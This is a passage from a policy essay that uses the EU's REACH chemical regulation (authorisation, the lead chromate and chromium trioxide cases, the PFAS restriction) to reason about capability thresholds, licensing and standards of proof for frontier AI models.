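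OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it could create new routes to such harm. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

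Anthropic also sets its own thresholds. An earlier one covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A more demanding one, CB-2, concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements can both be true, but the judgment depends heavily on the threshold's wording, and Anthropic wrote the threshold, interpreted it and judged the result.

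Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include training compute, benchmark results, and the number of business and other users. This test resembles the "equivalent level of concern" in REACH's Article 57(f), but it mixes hazard with exposure and isn't tied to a particular harm. A widely used model with strong general abilities could qualify without anyone showing that it can do something dangerous.

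| System | Who makes the finding | Main evidence | Is "cannot rule out" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH listing | Public authorities, subject to the courts | A published dossier, open to comment | Not for the hazard itself |
| OpenAI's levels | OpenAI | Its own tests and any outside tests it accepts | Yes, in at least one case |
| Anthropic's thresholds | Anthropic | Its own tests and any outside tests it accepts | Yes, in at least one case |
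| EU designation | The Commission | Criteria in the Act, including compute and users | No, but above the compute threshold the developer must rebut a presumption |

The companies have sometimes acted on weaker evidence than REACH requires. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the earlier threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for hacking in February 2026 as a precaution, and it tightened controls on GPT-6 Astra while unsure whether that model was Critical.

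A "cannot rule out" test is sensible when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, and a company can adopt it without convincing a court. But it is too vague as a legal test. Nobody can completely rule out an ability in any large model, so a regulator could use the test against almost anyone. A developer that applies the test to itself can also decide when it has enough doubt to trigger the safeguards.

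A law could define the doubt more precisely by specifying tests and the score on each that counts as reassuring. A developer whose model scored worse, or that skipped a test, would owe the heavier duties until it produced better evidence. The regulator would still have to prove any hazard that the tests did not cover.

### A trigger whose author can rewrite it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

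A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company pauses while its rivals carry on, the public faces much the same danger and the careful company loses its influence. But the condition weakens the commitment most when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Because the trigger in this case was voluntary, Anthropic could change the consequence of crossing a threshold, even though the evidence for finding that a model had crossed it stayed the same. Under REACH, neither ECHA nor a chemical company can change the duties that follow from listing, because they are set out in the regulation and only the EU's legislature can change them.

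California's law on frontier AI falls in between. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it lets them write their own thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public would learn that a company had dropped a commitment to pause, but the law wouldn't stop the company from dropping it. A stronger law would set the minimum consequence of crossing a threshold and let developers add to it. It could also require developers to get the regulator's consent before weakening a threshold that one of their models is close to crossing.

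### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence of danger should be required before regulating. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the relevant evidence concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with tools such as web search. They found that research on many kinds of misuse had not established the marginal risk. On this view, a law based on speculation may burden useful models, miss the real problems, and protect large companies, which can best afford the paperwork.

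Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become a reason never to act. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research into whether smoking was harmful. AI developers control much of the evidence about their own models, and harms that have happened before are easier to study than new ones. They conclude that regulation should begin by producing evidence, for example by requiring developers to document and report risks.

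The two sides agree more than they appear to. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), by Bommasani and colleagues, also calls for governments to help generate evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts well-founded prediction as evidence, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. The two sides disagree mainly about what should happen to a model while the evidence is missing.

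REACH supports the first side in some respects. A listing must rest on evidence of a particular hazard, so companies can see why authorities listed a substance, and the bisphenol A listings survived years of litigation. Few substances face the heavier duties. The Candidate List has 253 entries, equal to about 1% of the more than 20,000 substances that companies have registered.

But that small share could also reflect inadequate testing. Authorities cannot list a substance for harming the unborn without the study that would show the harm, and when German reviewers examined dossiers for high-volume substances, 58% failed at least one important requirement. The list therefore does not show whether an unlisted substance is safe or untested.

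A company's incentives make this worse, because a test that reveals a hazard can trigger expensive duties. Suppose a test costs €200,000, there is a 20% chance that it reveals a grave hazard, and the resulting duties would cost the company €10 million. Testing then has an expected cost of €2.2 million, while not testing costs nothing. If the company puts the chance at 90%, the expected cost of testing rises to €9.2 million. A company therefore saves more by not testing when it has stronger reason to suspect a hazard.

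More generally, if a test costs T, the chance of a bad result is h and the resulting duties cost L, a company will choose to test only if leaving the question open costs it more than

T + hL

A moderate default duty costing €3 million would therefore persuade the first company to test but not the second. Treating an untested substance as hazardous would cost €10 million and persuade both. A company certain of a bad result might still skip the test to save €200,000, but it would owe the full duties anyway, so the public would lose little.

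The EU has recently taken a small step in this direction. It introduced new hazard classes for hormone disruption and for various persistent substances. From 1 November 2026, companies can no longer enter "hazard class not assessed" for these classes in their dossiers, according to the National Law Review's *New CLP Hazard Classes*. If a substance does not meet the criteria, the company should explain why. Companies therefore have to consider these hazards, but they don't have to run a new study and may still be able to give a lack of data as their reason.

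The REACH record supports requiring tests of AI systems before there is evidence of danger, and basing the heavier duties on the results. Casper and colleagues are right about early testing, because a regulator that waits for developers to volunteer evidence will mostly receive favourable evidence. The advocates of demonstrated hazard have the better case on what should trigger the heavier duties, except that a developer that has not produced the evidence should owe those duties until it does.

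This rule would also give developers a new reason to run weak tests, since a reassuring result would release them from the default. If the regulator can't tell a thorough test from a token one, developers will submit poor evidence instead of none.

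## Requiring permission for the most hazardous cases

Authorisation puts more of the burden of proof on companies than any other duty in REACH. Once a substance is in Annex XIV, it is banned by default, so a company that fails to make its case can no longer use it.

Under the four AI laws compared earlier, a developer may have to notify, test or publish, but it doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model. Some people have proposed requiring permission. The record of authorisation under REACH is useful for judging such proposals because courts have ruled on how good a company's proof must be.

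### How a company gets permission

Each entry in Annex XIV has a latest application date, at least 18 months before the sunset date on which the ban takes effect. Article 56 of the regulation, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021), lets a company that applied by the latest application date keep selling or using the substance after the sunset date until the Commission decides. A company that applies later must stop at the sunset date and wait for the decision.

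The applicant describes each use, assesses its risks and analyses the alternatives. If the applicant shows that it adequately controls the risk, which usually means keeping exposure below the no-effect level, the Commission must grant permission. Applicants can't use this ground for very persistent substances or for carcinogens without a known safe level. If the applicant relies instead on benefits and the lack of an alternative, the Commission may grant permission but doesn't have to.

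ECHA publishes a broad description of the uses and invites outsiders to suggest alternatives. The applicant can comment on the draft opinions of ECHA's risk committee (RAC) and socio-economic committee (SEAC). The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. Permission comes with conditions and a review period. A company that wants to continue beyond that period must submit a new report at least 18 months before it ends.

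### Lead chromates

Two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, give paint a bright, durable colour. Companies have used them on steel bridges, cranes, warning signs and roads. The pigments cause cancer and harm reproduction, so the EU added them to Annex XIV in 2012, with a sunset date of 21 May 2015. The supplier DCC Maastricht applied to sell them for six uses two days before the latest application date.

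Outsiders soon questioned whether the pigments were needed. According to one response to ECHA's consultation, alternatives were available on the EU market for all six uses, under certain conditions. Two member states and Norway reported that nobody in their countries used lead chromates for yellow road markings, and one of the two member states had banned that use 20 years earlier. The Commission accepted that there were alternatives but thought they performed less well. Twenty-three member states voted for its draft, three voted against and two abstained.

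The Commission granted permission in September 2016, but only where the pigments' performance was necessary and nothing else could match it. It also gave DCC Maastricht's customers until June 2017 to send ECHA detailed proof that they needed the pigments.

Sweden challenged the decision, and the General Court annulled it in March 2019. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) quotes the main passage of the judgment, which says that if uncertainties remain about whether alternatives are available, the applicant "has not discharged the burden of proof" and cannot receive permission.

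The Commission appealed, arguing that nobody could meet this standard because new information can always overturn a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the appeal in February 2021. It said that applicants don't have to prove anything with absolute certainty, and that the Commission may grant permission if it has examined enough reliable information in detail and the remaining uncertainties are negligible. In this case, the Commission had asked customers for proof of need after granting permission, which showed that it was still unsure. Limiting the permission to cases of real need didn't justify the decision either, because the regulation already imposes that limit.

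The Commission also claimed that it had set the acceptable loss of performance at zero, so that no alternative qualified. The Court replied that such a rule would itself be unlawful. REACH aims to replace these substances, and few would be replaced if the substitute had to be at least as good in every respect.

An alternative can be available in general but not feasible for a particular applicant, perhaps because equipment used by the applicant's customers can't handle it. The applicant can still get permission if the benefits outweigh the risk, but it must submit a substitution plan with a timetable for switching to the alternative. According to the European Commission, an alternative still in the laboratory doesn't count as available.

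DCC Maastricht had applied for permission in time, so the annulment returned it to the position of a company awaiting a decision. It could keep selling the pigments, although the General Court had assumed that annulment would take them off the market. The company was also no longer bound by the permission's limits of 2,100 tonnes a year for the yellow pigment and 900 for the red. The Court of Justice therefore kept the old decision's effects in force until the Commission made a new one.

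### Chromium trioxide

Platers dissolve chromium trioxide in baths to coat metal and plastic parts with chromium. The finished coating contains no chromium trioxide, but workers can breathe in chromium(VI), the form of chromium that causes lung cancer. The compound's sunset date under REACH was in September 2017.

In May 2015, seven suppliers of chromium trioxide applied jointly for permission for six uses, including decorative plating, which is used on car parts and bathroom fittings. A plater can rely on its supplier's permission, so a single application could cover much of the European industry. ECHA's *Opinion on an Application for Authorisation for Chromium trioxide use* (2016) shows how little the applicants knew about the workplaces involved. They thought the application might cover up to 1,559 decorative plating sites, but their measurements of workers' exposure came from 10, all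 in Germany and France. Many other sites had measured the air only at fixed points, and companies outside the applicants' consortium sent no exposure data.

RAC found that the working conditions described in the application did not limit the risk, although it expected the conditions it suggested to help. SEAC found no suitable alternative and saw no reason to reject the applicants' claim that the benefits outweighed the risk. The recommended review period was four years.

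The Commission gave permission for most of the uses in December 2020, over five years after the application. The European Parliament challenged the decision, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled the permission for functional chrome plating, which makes parts hard-wearing, and for surface treatment in aerospace and several other industries (case C-144/21). Decorative plating was not part of the dispute. The evidence for the other uses was also thin, with exposure data from 23 sites for functional plating and 11 for surface treatment.

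Under the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), applicants must now describe a use precisely enough for someone to judge the alternatives; "various items" is too vague. They must also justify the function and level of performance they need. Their exposure data must represent every site, and for sites without data they must show that conditions are similar enough to those at the measured sites. The Commission found that 12 pending applications fell short, mostly because the applicants had not justified the performance they claimed to need.

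The Parliament won its case, but the Court kept the annulled permission in force for a year to give the Commission time to replace it. The Commission missed the deadline, so since 20 April 2024, platers covered by the original application have been able to carry on as if they were still waiting for a first decision. The permission's conditions and monitoring duties no longer bind them.

An AI law should avoid this result by keeping the last set of conditions in force whenever a licence lapses or a court annuls it. The developer would then gain nothing from a regulator's mistake or delay.

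### How the risk and the benefits compare

RAC assumes that no exposure to chromium(VI) is safe. In 2013, it estimated that breathing 1 microgram per cubic metre at work for 40 years causes about four extra lung cancers per 1,000 workers. The estimate is linear, so half the exposure carries half the risk. ECHA acknowledges that the estimate may overstate the risk at low exposures.

Take an invented workshop where 50 platers breathe 2 micrograms per cubic metre. Each has an extra risk of 0.8%:

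50 × 0.008 = 0.4 cancers over 40 years, or 0.01 a year

If society values avoiding one cancer at €4 million, the expected harm is €40,000 a year. If closing the plating line would cost €500,000 a year, the benefits of keeping it open far outweigh the risk, and would still do so if the true exposure were five times higher. But 1,500 such workshops would together cause about 15 extra cancers a year.

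With numbers like these, most industrial uses would pass the benefit test. The requirement to show that no suitable alternative exists is therefore likely to matter more, and it was central to both court cases. The estimate can also help set conditions. Better ventilation that halved exposure would avoid €20,000 of expected harm a year in each workshop, so it would be worth installing if it cost less than that.

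### From permission to restriction

A plater that no longer trusted the joint application could apply for itself, and many did. ECHA reportedly received about 230 applications from 2021 to 2025, nearly 90% of them for chromium(VI) substances. The European Commission described this number as well beyond current capacities. In March 2026, RAC and SEAC adopted five opinions on applications and agreed on 11 drafts, all concerning chromium(VI), according to the Czech report *Březnová jednání RAC a SEAC* (Průmyslová ekologie, 2026).

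At the Commission's request, ECHA proposed an EU-wide restriction on certain chromium(VI) substances in April 2025. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, explains that the restriction could replace authorisation. Every user would then follow common rules instead of applying individually. The proposal also covers barium chromate, which companies might otherwise adopt as an equally hazardous substitute, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) Advances REACH Restriction Proposal for Certain Chromium(VI) Substances*.

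The European Chemicals Agency's Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC) agreed a draft opinion on 13 hexavalent chromium compounds and consulted on it until August 2026 (EU Chemicals Platform, *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium*, 2026). In November it adopted a final opinion in favour of restricting them, according to the Slovak news agency TASR (*Európska chemická agentúra podporila obmedzenia večných chemikálií*). The Commission and the member states still have to act on the opinion, so companies need authorisations in the meantime.

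Individual permission suits a hazard with a few users whose circumstances differ. Hundreds of platers run similar baths, face similar risks and have the same possible substitutes, so judging each one separately meant asking nearly the same questions hundreds of times. The joint application had made the opposite mistake by treating very different customers as if they were alike. An AI regulator should expect the same problem if a dangerous capability becomes common. It could license the first few models with that capability, then write general rules once there are dozens.

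### Does authorisation make companies switch?

The Commission has rarely refused an application outright. Some campaigners call the system a toll road because a company can keep using a substance once it pays the fee and completes the paperwork. The chromium trioxide case supports their criticism, since platers could keep using the substance for years without a valid decision.

Companies complain that the system is slow and uncertain. Eurospace (2026), which represents Europe's space industry, wants a "more predictable, legally certain and practical framework" in place of authorisation for chromium(VI). It also reports that the use of chromium(VI) has already fallen significantly under the current system. This claim carries some weight because it comes from a critic, but Eurospace's announcement gives no figures. Eurospace was also arguing against strict new limits at the time, and saying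 that industry is already cutting back helps that argument.

Companies with good alternatives may never apply, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that authorisation has failed. Suppose that 100 companies use a substance when it enters Annex XIV. Eighty switch before the sunset date, 20 apply and the Commission refuses one. The refusal rate is 5%, but 81 companies have stopped using the substance. With the same refusal rate, only about 14 or 15 would have stopped if 10 had switched and 90 had applied.

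A fall in use within the EU may not mean that companies have switched to a substitute, either. Authorisation doesn't apply to imported articles, and a chrome-plated tap contains no chromium trioxide when it arrives. A company can therefore have the plating done abroad, where different workers bear the risk, and count as having stopped using chromium trioxide. Tracking the products to see whether their makers had switched to another coating would give better evidence of substitution.

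The prospect of a ban probably does more to encourage companies to switch to other substances than the decisions on applications do. A company planning a new factory has to consider that it may lose the substance, and that even a successful application will bring permission for only a few years. Once a company has applied in time, the pressure weakens, because it loses little by delay. An AI law could keep up the pressure by charging an applicant more, or allowing it fewer users, for every month it leaves a request for evidence unanswered.

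AI developers could easily move production abroad, because they can serve European customers from data centres on another continent. Whether a developer needs a licence should therefore depend on where it offers its model as well as where it trains or runs it.

### Who should apply for an AI licence

The chromium suppliers knew their product well but knew little about how platers used it. Similarly, an AI developer knows its model, while the companies that deploy the model know their customers and the tools connected to it. If only developers applied, a licence might cover thousands of deployments that nobody had examined, but if every deployer had to apply, the regulator would spend its time reading near-identical applications.

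A sensible compromise would be for the developer to apply once and divide the intended uses into classes. The European Commission accepts such groups from chemical companies, provided that the products in each group need similar function and performance and that inspectors can tell which group a product belongs to. For AI, one class might be answering customers' questions without internet access, and another might be testing a company's own network for security flaws. A deployer whose use fell within an approved class would notify the regulator and follow the conditions, while any other deployer would have to submit its own application.

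The developer would also have to show that its evidence fits each class. The chromium applicants had to send out questionnaires and often got no answer. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it, within the limits of privacy law, so it has much less excuse for missing data. A developer that intends to publish the weights won't be able to enforce conditions on users, so it should have to base its case on the most dangerous use that a capable stranger could find.

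REACH requires a company to get permission to use a listed substance itself, as well as to sell it. This is worth copying, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### What counts as a safer alternative

Suppose a company wants to use a model with expert knowledge of viruses to write letters for hospital patients. A model that knows much less virology would do the job, so the company has a suitable alternative. A laboratory designing vaccines may not have one, because whether an alternative is suitable depends on what the use requires.

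Developers will want to compare models on overall performance. By that measure, the newest model would almost never have an alternative, since it was released because it outperforms the others. The lead chromates ruling rejects a similar argument for pigments. An AI law could likewise state that some loss of speed, accuracy or convenience is acceptable, and require the applicant to show what level of performance its use needs and why.

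Applicants may also argue that customers insist on the best model. Chemical companies make this argument about substitutes, and the European Commission now expects robust evidence for it. The companies must show that they explained to customers why the substance must be phased out, and that the customers still couldn't manage with lower performance. An AI developer could have customers try a safer model for a month and report how much worse their work was.

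The alternative may be a safer way of deploying the same model. The model could run without internet access, be available only to vetted users, or have every request filtered. Under REACH, alternatives include technologies as well as substances, and an AI regulator should define them just as broadly. Otherwise a developer could truthfully report that no other model was good enough, even though a safer deployment of its own model would have been.

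The decision is harder when the only safer model belongs to a competitor, because refusing the licence would give the competitor the market, at least for a time. REACH allows a pigment supplier to lose its business to the maker of a safer pigment. But only a few companies develop frontier AI, so the regulator would have to consider whether the competitor could supply everyone and whether it would become too powerful. If the applicant could make its own model equally safe within six months, the best answer might be the equivalent of a substitution plan, in which the regulator permits a limited release and sets deadlines for the developer to add each safeguard.

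A four-year licence is reasonable for a plating process that changes slowly, but in that time many safer competitors to an AI model would probably appear, and people would find new ways to misuse the model. A licence of six or twelve months would suit it better, with an earlier review if somebody defeated the safeguards.

### Benefits against a small chance of catastrophe

SEAC can compare the cost of closing a plating line with an expected number of cancers. Across thousands of workers, the yearly number will stay fairly close to the average. An AI model that might enable a catastrophe is different, because it will most likely do no harm but could do an enormous amount.

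The benefit side is a little easier, although developers can easily exaggerate it. Suppose a model would bring society €20 billion of benefits over a one-year licence, while the best model already permitted would bring €18 billion if people used that instead. Refusing the licence would cost society €2 billion. If a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the benefits outweigh the risk only when the probability of catastrophe is below

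€2 billion / €1 trillion = 0.2%

A developer that counted the full €20 billion would reach a limit of 2%, ten times as high. Applicants should therefore have to measure benefits against the best permitted alternative. The gain over that alternative will often be modest, because another good model is usually available. But it may be very large in some uses, such as finding a treatment for a disease that earlier models couldn't help with.

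Even a 0.2% chance of catastrophe a year seems far too high to accept for one model. If ten companies each held such a licence and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% a year. Most of the people at risk would have no say in the decision and might gain little from it. A plater at least earns wages from the work that exposes him, although that doesn't make his exposure fair.

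REACH's benefit test sets no ceiling on risk, so a large enough benefit can in principle justify any risk for which there is no suitable alternative. One remedy is a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe that applies however large the benefit. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, has long used a limit of this kind for industrial hazards, treating a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as roughly the most that any member of the public should have to tolerate. A ceiling for events that could kill thousands would have to be much lower.

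Even with a ceiling, a regulator has to estimate the probability, which it can do by asking what would have to go wrong and estimating the likelihood of each step. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone with the necessary skill and intent tries to misuse a model in a given year, a 5% chance that they get past the safeguards, and a 2% chance that they then succeed because of the model's help. The combined probability is 1 in 10,000. Each figure is open to dispute, and an attacker good at one step may be good at the others, which would raise the combined probability. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which safeguard the case depends on and what evidence would change the answer.

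### Approving AI models like medicines

Proposals to license AI often take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, argued for an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, called for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release.

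A drug company needs the FDA's consent to begin testing a drug on people. Trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to a few hundred patients and then to a larger group, often of several thousand. To sell the drug, the company must show that the drug is safe enough for its stated use and provide substantial evidence that it works. These rules apply to every new drug, whereas REACH requires permission only for substances already identified as hazardous. Selective licensing suits AI better, since most models are not dangerous enough to justify the cost of licensing them.

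The staged trials are the most useful part to copy. A developer could begin with a hundred supervised users, then move to ten thousand, and would need the regulator's agreement for each expansion. This would expose common failures while few people could be hurt, but it would do much less to reveal rare ones. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The FDA can tolerate that uncertainty because a rare side effect harms only some of the patients who take the drug, and the agency can withdraw it when reports come in, but a single catastrophic misuse of an AI model could harm millions of people who never used it.

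In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that FDA-style approval fits AI poorly in several areas. The product is hard to define, some harms are too uncertain to be given meaningful probabilities, risks can spread from one place to another, and many companies take part in building and deploying a system. Carpenter and Ezell didn't reject approval altogether, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

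Authorisation under REACH partly solves the problem of defining the product, because each permission covers a combination of substance, use and applicant. An AI licence could likewise name the model version, the tools connected to it and the class of users. The problem of deep uncertainty would remain whatever form the licence took.

Another common criticism is that licensing protects established companies, which can afford lawyers and may help to write the rules. It is reasonable to be suspicious when the head of a leading developer asks for licences. The chromium case partly supports this criticism, because existing users could carry on during years of delay while a newcomer had to wait. Licensing would do less damage if only models above a capability threshold needed a licence. A small company training a modest model would not have to apply, and one that trained a dangerous model would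 pose much the same risk as a large company with the same model.

### Is a demand for proof a ban in disguise?

Nobody can prove that a model will never cause harm, so a law that demanded such proof would ban every model while appearing to offer permission. The Commission made a similar complaint in the lead chromates case. The Court answered that applicants can succeed if any remaining uncertainty is negligible.

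The objection confuses how safe a model must be with how sure the regulator must be that it is that safe. Suppose a law allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the evidence suggests that a model's true risk is either 1 in a million, well within the limit, or 1 in 100, far outside it. The table compares four standards of proof for different probabilities that the true risk is 1 in 100.

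| Standard of proof | 20% chance that the risk is 1 in 100 | 4% chance | 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not that the model meets the limit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| At least 95% sure that it meets the limit | Refuse | Permit | Permit |
| Average risk, allowing for doubt, is within the limit | Refuse (about 1 in 500) | Refuse (about 1 in 2,500) | Permit (about 1 in 20,000) |
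| Certain that it meets the limit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the last standard would amount to a ban. The first is far too weak for this purpose, because it would permit a model whose average risk was 20 times the limit. Even 95% confidence isn't enough, because a 4% chance of being badly wrong matters a great deal when the mistake would be a catastrophe. The third standard therefore seems the best of the four. The Court of Justice gave no figure for "negligible", but an AI law could define it this way, as doubt too small to push the average risk over the limit.

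Some models would still fail, and the law would in effect ban them until the developer improved the safeguards or produced better evidence, which is the purpose of a licence. The objection is fairer when no available test could ever move a model from the first column of the table to the third. A law can guard against that by stating in advance what evidence would be enough for each class of use. If nobody knows what would be enough for unrestricted release, the regulator should say so and offer a narrower licence whose conditions developers can meet.

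Delay could also act as a ban, even though nobody voted for one. A new model has no existing users to protect, so its developer would have to wait for an answer, like a chemical company that applied too late. If the answer took as long as it did for chromium trioxide, the model would be obsolete before the developer could release it. The law therefore needs to set a deadline and a default outcome if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward developers for overwhelming the regulator with paperwork, but they would suffer for its understaffing if refusal were automatic. A better default would be to allow a small supervised release, on standard conditions, until the regulator decides.

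## Banning or limiting uses across the market

Companies cannot apply for individual exemptions from a REACH restriction. Some restrictions are complete bans, while others are narrower, such as a limit on the nickel that earrings may release or a ban on selling certain paint strippers to the public. Authorities have to prove that a restriction is necessary because it can end a business that has broken no rules.

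### How authorities make their case

Authorities must show an unacceptable risk that calls for EU-wide action, but Article 68 of REACH doesn't define "unacceptable". For many substances, authorities try to show that people's exposure exceeds the no-effect level. For a very persistent substance, they can argue that no level in the environment is known to be safe, so any release adds to the risk. To justify EU-wide action, they typically point out that the pollution or products cross borders, or that differing national bans would disrupt trade.

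The authority announces its plan in a public register and then has a year to submit a dossier. The dossier has to cover the hazard, the exposure, the shortcomings of existing rules, the alternatives, and the reasons for choosing this measure over others. ECHA publishes it and takes comments for six months. RAC has nine months from publication to give its opinion, and SEAC has twelve, including a 60-day consultation on its draft.

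The Commission then has three months to draft the restriction and must explain any departure from the opinions. Member states vote on the draft by qualified majority, and the European Parliament or the Council of national governments can then block it.

A company that wants an exemption has a good reason to describe its use in the consultation, but a company that hopes the whole proposal will fail for lack of evidence has a reason to keep quiet.

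### Two shorter routes

Article 68(2) lets the Commission skip the dossier and both opinions when it restricts consumer uses of a substance classified in category 1A or 1B for causing cancer, inheritable mutations or harm to reproduction. In 2018, the Commission used this route to limit 33 such substances in clothing, shoes and other textiles. Nobody had to estimate how many people the textiles were harming, though member states still voted on the restriction.

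In effect, the law presumes that the risk is unacceptable when the public is exposed to a grave hazard. That presumption is reasonable for consumers, who can't measure their own exposure and don't wear protective equipment at home. An AI law could presume the same when a model has a proven dangerous capability and anyone can use the model without checks.

The other route is for emergencies. Under Article 129, a member state that has good grounds for urgent action can restrict a substance at once, even one that complies with REACH. It must immediately send its reasons and evidence to the Commission, ECHA and the other member states. The Commission then has 60 days to approve the measure for a limited period or order the member state to withdraw it. If the Commission approves a restriction, the member state has three months to propose one for the whole EU.

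France used this clause in 2013 to ban cellulose insulation containing ammonium salts, which could give off ammonia in homes. Manufacturers had adopted the salts to replace boron compounds that can harm reproduction. The Commission approved the French ban that October, and an EU-wide limit on ammonia from such insulation followed in 2016.

### The PFAS proposal

PFAS, the family of persistent chemicals at the centre of the DuPont case, are the largest test of the restriction procedure so far. *Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (Halleux, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes uses from frying pans and raincoats to medical devices and computer chips. Most PFAS either persist in the environment or break down into others that do. Studies link some PFAS to liver damage and to kidney and testicular cancer.

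Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden announced their plan to restrict PFAS in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. (Norway is outside the EU but applies REACH.) In January 2023 they submitted a proposal covering more than 10,000 substances. It would ban every use without a specific exemption, including uses its dossier did not mention.

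ECHA received more than 5,600 comments, as National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026) reports. In August 2025 the five authorities published a revised proposal that assessed eight more sectors, including printing, machinery, seals and military equipment, and considered letting some uses continue under strict emission limits. ECHA decided that its committees would not examine the added sectors in detail, because this would have delayed their opinions well beyond 2026.

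In its final opinion, adopted in March 2026, RAC found that existing rules do not control the risks and that a full ban would generally cut emissions more than a ban with exemptions. RAC estimates that a comprehensive restriction could reduce emissions by about 96% over 30 years, according to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). In its draft opinion, published the same month, SEAC rejected a full ban because several uses have no good substitute. It preferred to exempt uses where the costs of a ban to society would outweigh the benefits.

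SEAC kept this position in the final opinion it adopted by consensus on 19 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026). The table combines the exemption periods in the original proposal with SEAC's advice on the eight sectors.

| Use of PFAS | Proposed treatment | When the ban would begin |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Ban after a general transition period | After 18 months |
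| Alternatives in development but not yet available | Five-year exemption after the transition | After 6.5 years |
| No known alternative, or one that will take too long to certify | Twelve-year exemption after the transition | After 13.5 years |
| Any use in the eight sectors that the committees did not assess | Temporary exemption | Not until someone has assessed the use |

SEAC thought other uses might also deserve exemptions but lacked the data to say which. A company could lose such a use even though nobody had shown that banning it would do more good than harm. In the eight unassessed sectors, by contrast, a use can continue by default, even if a substitute is on sale.

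Greenpeace, quoted in news.at's *Wissenschaftliche Prüfung für PFAS-Verbot in der EU abgeschlossen*, objects that blanket exemptions for whole industries reward companies that put off switching. The European drug industry's association warns that companies will move production abroad unless medicines get clear and lasting exemptions, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The Commission could partly satisfy both by giving the eight sectors a fixed date by which they must justify each use. Without a date, the sectors have little reason to supply the missing evidence.

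RAC also wants companies with exempt uses to monitor emissions, label products and write a management plan for each site. SEAC supported extra measures in general but had too little information to weigh the costs and benefits of those proposed (ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026)).

The Commission now has to draft the restriction, and Boursorama gives early 2027 as the expected date. In National Law Review's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (2026), the law firm Keller and Heckman instead expected the final regulation in 2029 or 2030. On that schedule, the longest of these exemptions would last into the 2040s.

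Without waiting for an EU-wide restriction, France banned PFAS in cosmetics, clothing, shoes and ski wax from January 2026, and Denmark banned sales of clothing and footwear containing PFAS from July.

### Treating thousands of substances as one

The proposal defines PFAS by their structure. With a few exceptions, it covers any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a specified kind. The main argument for such a broad group is that it prevents companies from replacing a banned substance with a harmful relative, which regulators call regrettable substitution. For example, receipt makers moved from bisphenol A to bisphenol S. Among PFAS, GenX replaced PFOA in making fluoropolymers (plastics such as the non-stick coating PTFE), and PFBS replaced PFOS. Both replacements are now on the Candidate List.

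Restricting PFAS one at a time would take far too long. In *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), the European Court of Auditors found that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average. Companies make and use more than 1,400 of them, so restricting them all would take about 350 years if authorities could handle 20 at a time.

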